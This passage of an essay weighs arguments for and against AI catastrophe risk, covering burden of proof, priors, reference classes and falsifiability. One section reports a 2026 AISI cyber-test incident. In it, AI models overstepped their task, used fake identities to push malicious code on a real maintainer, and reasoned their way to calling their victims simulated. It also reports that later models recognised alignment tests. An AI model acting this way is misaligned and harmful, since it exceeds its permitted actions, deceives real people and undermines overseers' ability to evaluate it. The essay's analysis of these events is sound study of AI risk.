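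This commenter thought not, mainly because practical experience should count. Someone who has designed AI systems can judge which designs would be stupid better than someone who hasn't, and people would accept this on any other topic. The commenter also argued that few real systems had a separate module containing a fixed goal, as the scenarios seemed to require. The advocates relied on armchair reasoning, which nobody had shown to work for this subject. If there was only one main argument for catastrophe, refuting it would be enough.

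The other commenter replied that Loosemore had not built an AI with human-level abilities either, so both men were relying on armchair reasoning. Such reasoning works if the premises are true and the logic is valid, and one has to check both. The scenarios did not need a separate goal module, because someone could ask an obedient AI for as many paperclips as possible by morning. It would be reasonable to worry even if 99% of the workable designs were safe and 1% led to disaster. Nobody had dismissed the argument without addressing it, because Yudkowsky had debated Loosemore for years before giving up.

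The second commenter has the stronger argument on that last point. A person who has answered an objection several times may decline to answer it again, but a newcomer who sees only the insult can't tell whether he is tired of answering or has no answer. Yudkowsky could easily have linked to an earlier reply, and that would have met his burden of proof.

The point about experience has some merit, but less than it seems to. Experience with the AI of 2014 gave people some idea of what engineers were likely to build, but it was much less useful for predicting how a far more capable system would behave, which neither side could observe at the time.

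### A test of the objection

AI systems now work on long tasks by themselves, so part of the objection has become testable. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well several AI models could attack a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a model went beyond the task in 10 of 122 runs and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

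The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In its written reasoning during the attack, the model treated its targets as simulated characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this was a reasonable mistake. They recreated the situation without an internet connection. A model on a long task relies on summaries of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet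 was real. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5's answers usually described the attack as harmful and out of bounds, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 in place, it still attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in conditions where their answers described the attack as harmful to real people. For three of them, though, the gap between answers and conduct almost vanished when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

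These findings count against the claim that an AI that understands what people want will act on that understanding. They also weaken Loosemore's contrast between two kinds of design. Today's language models are neural networks, which resemble his swarm design much more than the rigid logic he blamed. Their sensitivity to context did not prevent the attacks.

But the models did not behave quite like the Nanny, which understands the objection and rejects it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it pointed out that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects contain one too. All the clearly invalid reasons they found favored the conclusion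 that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could therefore go on. They call this "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic reported similar "biased reasoning" in separate incidents. People also find reasons to believe what suits them, so Loosemore's seven billion examples are less reassuring than he thought.

Some of the evidence supports him. The models' answers show that they can often recognise what people would object to, as he expected. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. He was also writing about superintelligence, which Mythos 5 is not, so he could say that a more capable system would notice the inconsistency and resolve it.

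Järviniemi and colleagues' larger evaluation gives that last defence little support. They ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so in 0.3% (Mythos 5.1) and 0% (Opus 5.5). But the later models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had improved or had only recognised the test. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for the more capable GPT-6 Astra, although GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

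This evidence bears mainly on the step from understanding to action. It does not test the claim that a superintelligence would repair its own goals. To look for such evidence, researchers first had to separate that step from the rest of the argument. Anyone who dismissed the whole paper as confused in 2014 would also have dismissed a testable claim.

### Dismissing an idea by the company it keeps

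Loosemore argued about how AI would work. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski did too, in a popular talk, but he also drew on what sort of idea AI risk is and what sort of people believe it. MIRI's 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* divides his case into 22 arguments, including 11 "inside-view" arguments, which are about AI itself. One of these is that Stephen Hawking was much cleverer than a cat but could not have made one do what he wanted. MIRI replies that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in its carrier.

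One of the inside-view arguments concerns "wooly definitions". An argument can seem to show that A implies C, because A implies B and B implies C, while using B in two different senses. For example, someone might argue that a program that does better on exams is more intelligent, and that more intelligent beings can outwit less intelligent ones, so a program that does better on exams can outwit people. Here "intelligent" means good at exams in the first premise and something much broader in the second.

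MIRI accepts that much low-grade futurism makes this mistake but says the best arguments for AI risk do not. Those arguments use some vague terms because nobody yet has precise ones, but a vague term can keep the same meaning throughout an argument. MIRI's test is to restate the argument without the suspect word. Humans can build submarines and particle accelerators, and mice can't. The abilities that explain this difference did not evolve for building submarines, so they must be fairly general, and they also look useful for planning and for winning conflicts. The argument still makes sense without the word "intelligence", though one may doubt how far the abilities generalise.

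This is a good test, and it divides the work fairly. A critic who says an argument equivocates should identify the word and give its two meanings. The advocate should then restate the argument without that word or withdraw it.

The other eleven are "outside-view" arguments. Among them are the claims that people who take superintelligence seriously hold grandiose beliefs, join something like a religion and risk developing a hero complex, and that people have often predicted the world was about to be transformed and were nearly all wrong. In a similar spirit, the Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI manipulating people and seizing resources "say more about us than they do about language models".

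MIRI objects that such arguments work equally well against ideas that turn out to be true. Many people had wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, someone taking the outside view would have rejected the prediction because hardly anyone in history could truthfully make it.

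Under Bayes' rule, the outside view supplies a starting probability, which the arguments can then change. Suppose that one in a hundred predictions of world-changing upheaval comes true, and a listener knows nothing else about the one concerning AI. She should give it a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99. If she then examines the arguments and finds them ten times as likely to look this good if the prediction is true as if it is false, the odds become 10 to 99, or about 9%. The 1% already reflects the failure of most such predictions, so she can't count that failure again to cancel the evidence.

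It is also unclear which past cases to compare AI risk with. It resembles prophecies of doom, most of which failed, but also warnings by technical experts about their own technology and cases in which a more capable species displaced a less capable one. Each comparison gives a different starting estimate, so anyone who chooses one without giving a reason is assuming the conclusion.

But MIRI overstates its case a little when it says that once someone has heard good arguments, it hardly matters whether the speaker looked like a crank. That is true for a listener who can tell good arguments from bad ones. People without the background may find a clever argument for a false conclusion just as convincing, so it makes sense for them to give weight to how such arguments have usually turned out. A LessWrong commenter discussing Cegłowski's talk conceded that people with little time may reasonably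 hold a moderately strong prior against the idea because of what it resembles.

Dismissing arguments by type can be a reasonable way to decide what to read, but it does not refute them, and it is a poor reason to ignore arguments one has already read. Evidence about storytellers also has little bearing on events that people did not make up, such as the one in July 2026.

### Privileging the hypothesis

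Advocates have their own quick way of dismissing objections. Yudkowsky coined the phrase "privileging the hypothesis" for giving one possibility special attention when no evidence favors it over the others. Suppose someone commits a murder in a town of a million people and leaves no clues, and a detective proposes that the police consider one resident, whom he names, as a suspect. He may say that nobody has ruled the man out, but nobody has ruled out the other residents either. Most of the work in solving the case is narrowing a million suspects to a handful, and the detective has skipped it.

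An advocate can make this complaint about a sceptic who suggests that a superintelligence might leave people alone because it finds them interesting. An AI could have an enormous number of goals, and the sceptic has picked a comforting one without giving a reason to expect it. The same complaint applies to an advocate who describes in detail how an AI will kill everyone with a particular invention.

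Answering the charge of privileging the hypothesis takes only some reason to single that hypothesis out. The detective could answer it by reporting that a neighbour heard shouting from the man's house, though this would fall far short of proving guilt. Loosemore also gave a reason to single out an AI that respects people's intentions. He argued that understanding intentions is part of the intelligence that would make an AI dangerous. His reason may not be good enough, but critics have to answer it to show that. They can't still accuse him of privileging the hypothesis, because he has given some evidence for it.

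### Repairing the objection first

One can state a vague objection precisely and see whether it holds up, instead of dismissing it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* for three objections they found mostly in newspapers, blogs and interviews. They noted that both sides of the debate use terms such as "catastrophic" and "existential" loosely, and they took existential risk to mean mainly the risk of human extinction.

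The first objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as spreading misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues list four ways this could happen, including by increasing hype and investment and by giving technology executives more influence. For each, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction is the cause, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which does not suggest that distant dangers had distracted him from present harms. They conclude that the objection is largely unsupported.

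Stating the objection precisely also shows that, even if it were sound, it would establish only that people should pay less attention to extinction, and the risk would be unchanged.

The second objection is that AI could destroy humanity only through human failings such as carelessness or malice, so it is enough to work on those. This objection is unclear about what counts as a failing. Several research teams might each act sensibly and produce results that are dangerous in combination. If this is not a human failing, the objection overlooks some catastrophes. If it is, then so is anything that leads to disaster, and preventing human failings just means preventing disasters. One might have to study AI takeover to find out which failings matter.

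The third objection is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. They could decide not to build it, refuse to give it weapons, or turn it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would switch off the computers. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, though he worries more about misuse. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligence, once built, could copy itself, break into military networks and plan for any attempt to shut it down. Before it is built, people would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop, and none of the leading AI companies joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

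The incident at AISI is a small test of Schmidt's question. People did notice, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no system set up to detect it, though general security monitoring picked up suspicious traffic.

The weakest part of the analysis is the reply about what happens after someone builds a superintelligence. It relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence to conclude that such an AI would get past any obstacle. A sceptic could accept the definition and doubt the inference. Cegłowski mentioned the emus that outmanoeuvred the Australian soldiers who tried to massacre them in the 1930s. MIRI answers that cleverer opponents win in the end if they can try repeatedly, as people have with rats. The disagreement is at least specific, and restating the objection helped to find it.

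Repairing objections takes work. Seven authors wrote a whole paper to deal with three. They say they were less concerned with what each critic meant than with a plausible version of the argument, so a critic may reply that they have refuted someone else's argument. Whoever repairs an objection also chooses its premises. One of the seven works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for the pause, and a sceptic might have built a stronger version of some of these arguments. The best safeguard is to show the restated argument to someone who believes it.

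### What a vague objection is worth

Suppose a woman who runs a foundation puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. A sceptic tells her that a really intelligent AI would have more sense than that. He may be making the strong claim that such an AI would act on what people want, which would lower her estimate to 1% if true. Or he may be making the weak claim that it would only understand what people want, which would leave her estimate at 10%. She thinks there is a 1 in 3 chance that he means the strong claim and, if he does, a 1 in 5 chance that it is true, so the chance that he has given her a sound objection is 1 in 15.

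new estimate = 10% − (1/3 × 1/5) × (10% − 1%) = 9.4%

The objection could in principle remove nine-tenths of the risk, but it is so vague and doubtful that it lowers her estimate by only 0.6 percentage points. She has taken it into account without refuting it.

This calculation gives weight to the strong claim only if the sceptic means it, because then someone who knows the subject is vouching for it. If she thinks the strong claim has a 1 in 5 chance of being true whether or not he means it, her estimate should be 8.2%. In that case it doesn't matter much which version of the objection he had in mind, and she should consider the best one herself.

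Whether to investigate further depends on what she has to decide. Suppose she is considering a $10 million safety programme that is worth $2 million for each percentage point of risk. At 9.4% it is worth $18.8 million, so she should fund it. If she asks the sceptic what he means, her estimate will go to 10% or 8.2%, and she should fund it either way. Her decision would change only if she discovered that the strong claim is true. The programme would then be worth $2 million, and she would be $8 million better off without it. There is a 1 in 15 chance that the strong claim is true, so an investigation certain to settle the question would be worth up to about $530,000 to her. If she gives the strong claim a 1 in 5 chance of being true whatever he means, the investigation would be worth up to $1.6 million.

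A foundation could commission a lot of research for that money. A person who is only deciding whether to sign a petition should probably ask one question and move on. Nobody needs to seek a refutation if no result would change what they do, unless they want to know the answer.

Small adjustments can add up, though. Suppose she hears ten such objections, each with an independent 1 in 15 chance of being sound, and any sound one would lower the risk to 1%. There is about an even chance that at least one is sound, so her estimate should be about 5.5%. If she had set each one aside because it made so little difference, her estimate would still be 10%. In practice the objections are seldom independent, and many rest on the same idea, that a very intelligent AI would be sensible. Hearing ten versions of that idea should change her estimate little more than hearing one, but finding out whether the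 idea is true is then more useful.

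## Does the burden fall on whoever says AI could be catastrophic?

Most sceptics say it does, because people who warn of an AI catastrophe are predicting something extraordinary that nobody has ever observed. People can imagine endless other disasters too, and nobody has time to disprove them all, so sceptics think they may set this one aside until someone proves it.

### The case for making advocates prove it

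In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) called the fear of killer AI a "category error". He argued that evolution made animals fight to survive, while AI is only mathematics and code, which people build, own and control. In his view it has no goals because it is not alive, and it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". He asked people who warn of catastrophe what their testable hypothesis was and how anyone would know that danger was near. He said they mostly had no answer except "You can't prove it won't happen!", yet some of them wanted measures as drastic as airstrikes on data centres.

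Anyone who offers only that answer is arguing from ignorance, and Andreessen is right to reject it. But he also claims that AI cannot have dangerous goals, and his toaster comparison does little to support this. The models that attacked an open-source project during AISI's test in July 2026 were not alive either. He also cannot assume that people will stay in control of AI, because that is the point in dispute.

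In *AI Dangers*, the computer scientists Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) pointed out that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chips' power, concerns hardware, not intelligence, and must eventually run into physical limits. Neural networks had improved dramatically, but almost entirely on narrow tasks such as recognising images, and with large sets of examples that people had labelled. None of these programs was improving itself in a loop. Copying the brain also looked unpromising, because biologists had mapped nearly all the connections in a nematode worm's nervous system by 2006 and still understood little about how its simple brain works.

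They concluded that the case for catastrophe rests largely on "mere logical possibility", which countless other threats share. Before responding to a threat, they wanted a good estimate of the risk and a good understanding of the science behind it. They thought climate change and gene editing met this standard and superintelligence did not. Meanwhile AI was already threatening people's jobs.

Devdatt Dubhashi later asked, in a Facebook discussion that Häggström reports, whether one must consider "every possible scenario however crazy" before calling other things more pressing. Clearly one need not, but this only defends a choice about what deserves attention. Dubhashi and Lappin also wrote that the probability of runaway machine intelligence was "exceedingly small", while admitting in the same sentence that a meaningful estimate was hard to compute. That is a claim about what to believe,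 and a lack of time to consider every scenario doesn't support it. Well-funded companies are also trying to build superintelligence, which isn't true of most crazy scenarios.

The mathematician David Sumpter (2013), in *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, went further and argued that people can be right to dismiss a prediction that later comes true. He imagined a woman in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who sees a chariot for the first time and predicts that such vehicles will one day move without horses, then fly, then drop bombs that can destroy whole cities. Her neighbours call this nonsense and tell her to help with the harvest. Sumpter thought they were right, because one passing chariot is hardly any evidence for flying bombers. It is much better evidence that someone could build a four-wheeled wagon to carry the crops. He compared an intelligence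 explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, to the bombers, and a robot that can stand up in a gust of wind to the wagon.

In *No nonsense*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2013) objected that people are not always much less likely to complete a much harder task. He had finished the Gothenburg half marathon on all 16 of his attempts. He put his chances for the next year at about 99.5% for completing the first 500 metres and 97% for finishing the race, though the whole race is many times harder. Sumpter replied that the example works only because there is plenty of data about runners. He argued that there is no such data about the future of AI, so nobody can choose between the many models that predict an intelligence explosion and the many that don't. He added that he had never called an explosion unlikely.

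If that reply is right and nobody can choose between the models, people should be uncertain, and they have no more reason to reject the alarming models than the reassuring ones. The neighbours' second good reason to ignore the prophecy was that they could do nothing about it, but people building AI now can at least decide how to build it.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) states the sceptics' position most carefully in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He takes the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, associated with Carl Sagan, and applies it to the claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds a mouse's. He argues that advocates must give "many excellent reasons" for this claim. It would not be enough to show that such growth is physically possible, that nothing rules it out, or that a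 few considerations suggest it. Until advocates supply those reasons, he thinks people should give the claim a low probability.

He also explains why he thinks it improbable to begin with. Fast growth seldom lasts. A famous 1960 model implied that world population would become infinite by 2026, but growth has slowed instead. Good ideas also tend to get harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

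Thorstad states a low prior and defends it, as Bayesians ask. But he is arguing against explosive growth, and he grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. AI could overtake people gradually and still become impossible to control, so someone who says AI could be catastrophic can accept most of what he says about growth.

### Häggström's reply

In May 2016 Dubhashi and Lappin gave a seminar attacking a book by Häggström. Häggström replied in a 2017 blog post, accusing them of "vulgopopperianism". A vulgopopperian knows a little of Popper's philosophy and likes the asymmetry in the swan example, where one black swan refutes "all swans are white". Whenever he meets two competing hypotheses, he finds some asymmetry that puts nearly the whole burden of proof on the one he dislikes. He takes the other for granted until someone conclusively proves the hypothesis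 he dislikes.

Häggström began from what he and his critics agreed on. Intelligence comes from physical processes, and evolution is unlikely to have reached the greatest intelligence possible when it produced the human brain. Superintelligence is therefore possible in principle, and the remaining question is whether people can build it fairly soon. He set out two hypotheses and assumed that exactly one is true:

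- H1: superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not achieve it by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
- H2: superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology can achieve it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

According to Häggström, Dubhashi and Lappin treated a superintelligent AI like a black swan, so that H1 stands until somebody builds one. He says they set aside all other evidence for H2 as showing mere logical possibility. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed scanning a human brain and copying its computations onto faster hardware. Häggström says they dismissed this whole programme after mentioning a single potential complication.

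Häggström then imagined an opposite vulgopopperian, "O.V.", who dislikes H1. O.V. says that if people can't build superintelligence by 2100, something must be stopping them, so the defenders of H1 should identify the obstacle and prove that nobody can get around it, for instance by proving that the only way to find a superintelligent design is to search blindly through an astronomical number of useless ones. Until they do, O.V. takes H2 for granted and says that their arguments show only that H1 is logically possible. Häggström thought this view exactly as arbitrary as his critics' view, and concluded that the two hypotheses should carry the same burden.

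O.V. is an effective invention because anyone who finds his demand unreasonable needs to explain why the original demand is any better. H2 would be easier to prove, since one working machine would be enough, whereas H1 might not be provable until 2100. But how easy a hypothesis is to prove has no bearing on how probable it is.

The accusation is less fair to what Dubhashi and Lappin published. They give evidence for H1 (the narrow tasks, the labelled data and the worm) instead of merely waiting for someone to build a superintelligence. The weakness of this evidence is that it describes the AI of about 2016, while H1 covers everything researchers might invent in the following 84 years.

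AI has since changed a great deal, in ways that favour H2. By late 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of AI research. H1 could still be true, since nobody has yet built an AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly everything, but its defenders can no longer argue that AI is confined to narrow tasks. Lappin has kept his position. According to *Urgent policy actions needed to address real AI threats, scientist reveals*, a publisher's announcement of his 2025 book, he sets aside fears of superintelligence as not rooted in the engineering of current systems.

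How much this progress should raise someone's confidence in H2 depends on her initial estimate. Suppose a woman in 2017 gave H2 a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and now judges that AI was five times as likely to advance this far if H2 is true as if H1 is. Her odds become 5 to 9, or about 36%. A friend who started at 50% and agrees about the evidence should now be at about 83%. But H2 could be true without leading to a catastrophe, and both of them may think people will manage to control whatever they build.

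### Must two rival hypotheses start level?

Häggström said it was reasonable to treat H1 and H2 symmetrically because it was not obvious in advance which was more plausible. Rival hypotheses don't always warrant symmetric treatment. A man who buys one of the 500 tickets in a raffle will either win or not win, but he needn't treat the two possibilities symmetrically.

The even-handed view cannot hold for every version of H2 either. If it gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, the same reasoning gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and also by 2500. But if all three figures were right, superintelligence would have no chance of arriving between 2050 and 2500. At least some of these dates need unequal priors, and people have to argue for those priors.

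What should be the same for both sides is the rule. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence a claim needs to reach even odds when its prior is p:

likelihood ratio needed = (1 − p) / p

To reach 50%, a claim that starts at 20% needs a likelihood ratio of 4, one that starts at 1% needs 99, and one that starts at one in a million needs nearly a million. A sceptic who thinks H2 began at 1% may therefore ask for much more evidence than an advocate who thinks it began at 20%, and he isn't a vulgopopperian if he can defend the 1%. Häggström's complaint is fair against people who rely on a low prior without defending it.

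### What "extraordinary" means

Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim in a footnote as one with a low prior probability. In that sense, the maxim follows from Bayes' rule. But people also call a claim extraordinary because it is unfamiliar or alarming, and neither makes it improbable. A total solar eclipse is unfamiliar to most people, yet astronomers can predict one to the minute. A man who has smoked for fifty years may be alarmed to hear that his lungs are damaged, even though the damage was likely.

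Extraordinary evidence may look ordinary. When a newspaper prints the winning lottery numbers, those numbers had a chance of one in many millions of being drawn. Readers are still right to believe the report, because a misprint would be very unlikely to produce exactly those numbers.

An advocate's post on LessWrong, *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, argues that "AI could be harmful" is an ordinary claim. It suggests that optimists picture a few scenarios, perhaps from films such as *Terminator*, find each of them improbable, and then judge the whole danger improbable. That reasoning is mistaken, because the total risk also includes scenarios that nobody has thought of. But "AI could be harmful" is a far weaker claim than "AI will probably kill everyone", which may still be extraordinary.

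"Extraordinary" could also mean contrary to what most people, or most experts, think. Yudkowsky rejects a version of the maxim that demands strong justification for departing from the majority view. His example is his own judgement of the Bank of Japan. Though not an economist, he had concluded from reading economics blogs that the bank's policy was costing the country trillions of dollars, and he thought events had vindicated him when growth picked up after the policy changed. Thorstad's *Epistemics* (2023) criticises this example, citing data that show no obvious change in the trend and noting that even the blogger Yudkowsky had relied on found the figure excessive.

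The episode is a fair warning to confident outsiders on both sides of the AI debate. The Bank's economists had at least studied monetary policy, whereas most people who find AI catastrophe outlandish have not studied AI. Those who have studied it disagree about the risk, but few consider catastrophe anywhere near as improbable as Russell's teapot. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median forecaster with a strong record on other events gave 0.38%. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 32 to raise the first estimate to even odds, and about 262 to raise the second. An advocate who says only that the risk is worth worrying about has less to prove, because he doesn't need to reach even odds.

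### Which past cases set the prior?

The essay that reports these forecasts, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, cites them as examples of guesswork. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. The essay argues that extinction by AI has no such class because it is "an event like no other", and that forecasters have no reliable theory to use instead. If the writers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would accept the figure without seeing their evidence.

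The same argument counts against a sceptic who says the probability is extremely small. If no past cases resemble this one, he has no basis for his figure either. In practice, people on both sides do make comparisons, and three are especially common.

Sceptics often compare AI with earlier technologies. Andreessen says that every important one, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic, and he refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, a collection of such panics. He grants that many new technologies have also had bad results. In notes on Andreessen's essay, Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted those results and, if so, where the archive includes them. His question is a good one, because a collection of false alarms can't show what proportion of alarms were false. No technology has wiped out humanity, which is some reassurance, but nobody would be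 around to record it if one had, and few earlier inventions could make plans of their own.

Cegłowski also compared warnings about AI to failed prophecies of doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes a common pattern in the many technological apocalypses that people have expected, but says that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning.

If people predict doom whether or not there is any danger, a prediction of doom is uninformative. A smoke alarm that goes off every evening gives the family no reason to think that the house is on fire or that it is safe, so they have to go and look. The long record of false prophecies is a good reason not to be frightened merely because other people are, but it doesn't show how dangerous AI is.

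Advocates prefer to compare AI with a more capable species. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) reports Stephen Hawking's version, in which computers might one day hold the power over us that we hold over less intelligent beings. People have driven many species to extinction, usually without meaning to, so this class yields a much higher figure. But unlike those species, people design the thing that might gain power over them. The comparison also assumes that superintelligence exists, so it can't help decide between H1 and H2.

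Someone who can't decide among the three can give each a weight. Suppose a man thinks earlier technologies suggest a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, failed prophecies suggest 1%, and more capable species suggest 30%. He trusts the first comparison most and gives them weights of 60%, 30% and 10%:

(0.6 × 0.1%) + (0.3 × 1%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 3.36%

Nearly all of his estimate comes from the comparison with species, which he trusts least. If he cut its weight from 10% to 1% and gave the difference to earlier technologies, his estimate would fall to about 0.7%. Sceptics therefore have good reason to attack the comparison with species, since adding more examples of harmless technologies will hardly change the estimate. An advocate who wants to include an alarming comparison should have to explain why it deserves even a tenth of the weight, because otherwise anyone could arrive at a high estimate by thinking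 of a frightening enough analogy.

### Does "lack of proof" count against an idea?

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis about superintelligence. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote a critical review. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that it was "insane" to criticise an idea because the evidence for it isn't conclusive, since that is a problem with the evidence and not with the idea. A commenter on LessWrong answered that a lack of conclusive evidence sounded like a problem with the idea.

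Harms asked the commenter to imagine someone making a wild claim before telescopes were invented and backing it with a convoluted philosophical argument. A listener lists the points for and against the claim. She may put the argument in the "for" column, or leave it out if it is too weak. But she shouldn't write "lack of proof" in the "against" column, because that only describes the list. If she gave the claim a 1% chance before she heard the argument and gives it about the same afterwards, she disbelieves it because her prior is low.

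The commenter objected that a whole book on a subject presumably contains the best arguments its authors could find, so if a reader finishes it and sees no convincing evidence, that should count against the thesis. Harms agreed that missing evidence counts against an idea when the idea predicts that the evidence would be there. If the thesis were that AI will *obviously* kill everyone, the lack of agreement among experts would be a strong reason to disbelieve it. But MIRI expects agreement to be hard to reach before dangerous AI arrives. Harms also described the book as a short introduction for the public, and said nobody should become extremely confident after reading one book on a wild and controversial topic.

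Harms is right about the list, and the commenter is right that a failed search for arguments can be evidence. Its strength depends on how likely the book was to be convincing if its thesis is true. Suppose a reader initially gives the thesis a 10% chance of being true. She thinks the book had a 60% chance of convincing her if the thesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false, since people can argue well for false conclusions. If the book doesn't convince her, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half, and her estimate should fall to about 5%. If she instead thinks such a short book had only a 30% chance of convincing her even if the thesis is true, the ratio is 0.7/0.8 and her estimate should fall only to about 9%.

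A sceptic who calls the thesis false needs either a reason to give it a low prior or a reason to expect that better arguments would have turned up by now if it were true. But when advocates choose a title that makes an unqualified claim, readers can fairly ask them to prove it.

### Isolated demands for rigor

Both sides can also set a standard of proof that they don't apply to themselves. In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) illustrates this by imagining the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who held that nobody can step into the same river twice, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. When ranchers catch him, he says that nothing stays the same over time, so the cow he took isn't the one they owned. But when he deposits his loot in a bank, he expects the banker to treat him as the same man when he comes back for it.

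In another of Alexander's examples, a "Science Czar" examines research on the minimum wage. When economists find that the minimum wage helps the economy, he asks for stronger statistics, then for a randomised trial, and then for proof that nobody has hidden contrary results. Each request is reasonable. Then somebody finds a statistically insignificant sign of harm in six restaurants in Ohio, and the Czar declares the question settled. Alexander does not object to strict standards, provided that a person would apply them equally to conclusions he likes.

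Andreessen fails this test. He asks the advocates for a testable hypothesis and for observations that would falsify it. In the same essay he predicts that every child will have an infinitely compassionate AI tutor, that AI will dramatically reduce deaths in war, and that it may save the world. He offers no test for these predictions and doesn't say what would change his mind.

The blog post *Taking AI risks seriously* puts more of the burden on optimists. It considers three reasons for optimism: that much more capable AI will be very hard to build, that people will use it responsibly, and that a sufficiently good AI will be smart enough not to harm anyone. The writer asks for "undeniable proof" of these claims but only for the danger to be plausible, because, he argues, the outcome would be so bad if the optimists were wrong.

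That could be a good reason, but he would have to apply it to every danger of similar size, including any that his own side's proposals might create. For example, someone could plausibly argue that a world that stops developing AI will fail to find a cure in time for some future plague. By the writer's standard, anyone who wants to stop AI would first need undeniable proof that this won't happen.

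## Are predictions of AI catastrophe unfalsifiable, and is that a reason to dismiss them?

Andreessen asked the people who warn of catastrophe what their testable hypothesis was. Other sceptics have looked for one in the advocates' writings and say they can't find it. They direct this charge mainly at MIRI, whose researchers are among the most pessimistic. Calling a claim untestable is more serious than saying it lacks evidence, because evidence may still turn up for a testable claim.

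In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI job-automation company Mechanize, posted a critical comment on MIRI's announcement of a new communications strategy. He thought several people at MIRI put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development. His own figure was below 20%. He complained that MIRI argued through vague analogies and metaphors and rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe. He argued that anyone whose model of the world supports such a sweeping claim should be able to use that model to make earlier predictions that others can check.

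### Predicting the end but not the middle

Yudkowsky answered this complaint by saying that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them. Barnett called that a cop-out, because it reverses the usual pattern in forecasting. Other commenters defended it with examples. People can make a reasonable prediction of the climate in 2100 even though nobody can predict the weather two months ahead. Any human chess player can predict losing to the program Stockfish without being able to predict its next move. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly have decayed after an hour, though the moment of decay is unpredictable.

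These examples are sound, but the theories behind them make intermediate predictions too. As one commenter noted, people who forecast the climate of 2100 nearly always have forecasts for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky it will appear beforehand, though perhaps not its colour. The atom's chance of surviving the hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion, but the same theory implies an even chance of decay in the first minute, which anyone with a thousand such atoms could check almost at once. So it is fair to ask advocates for the earlier predictions their own theory implies, but not for every detail of the next ten years.

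Barnett also objected to the chess example on the grounds that everyone knows what winning at chess means and that Stockfish will try to win. He asked why advanced AI would be playing against humanity at all, why all the AIs would be on one side, and whether "winning" means killing everyone or only ending up with more resources. These are good questions, and an advocate who answered them would have a more precise theory, which would probably yield some predictions.

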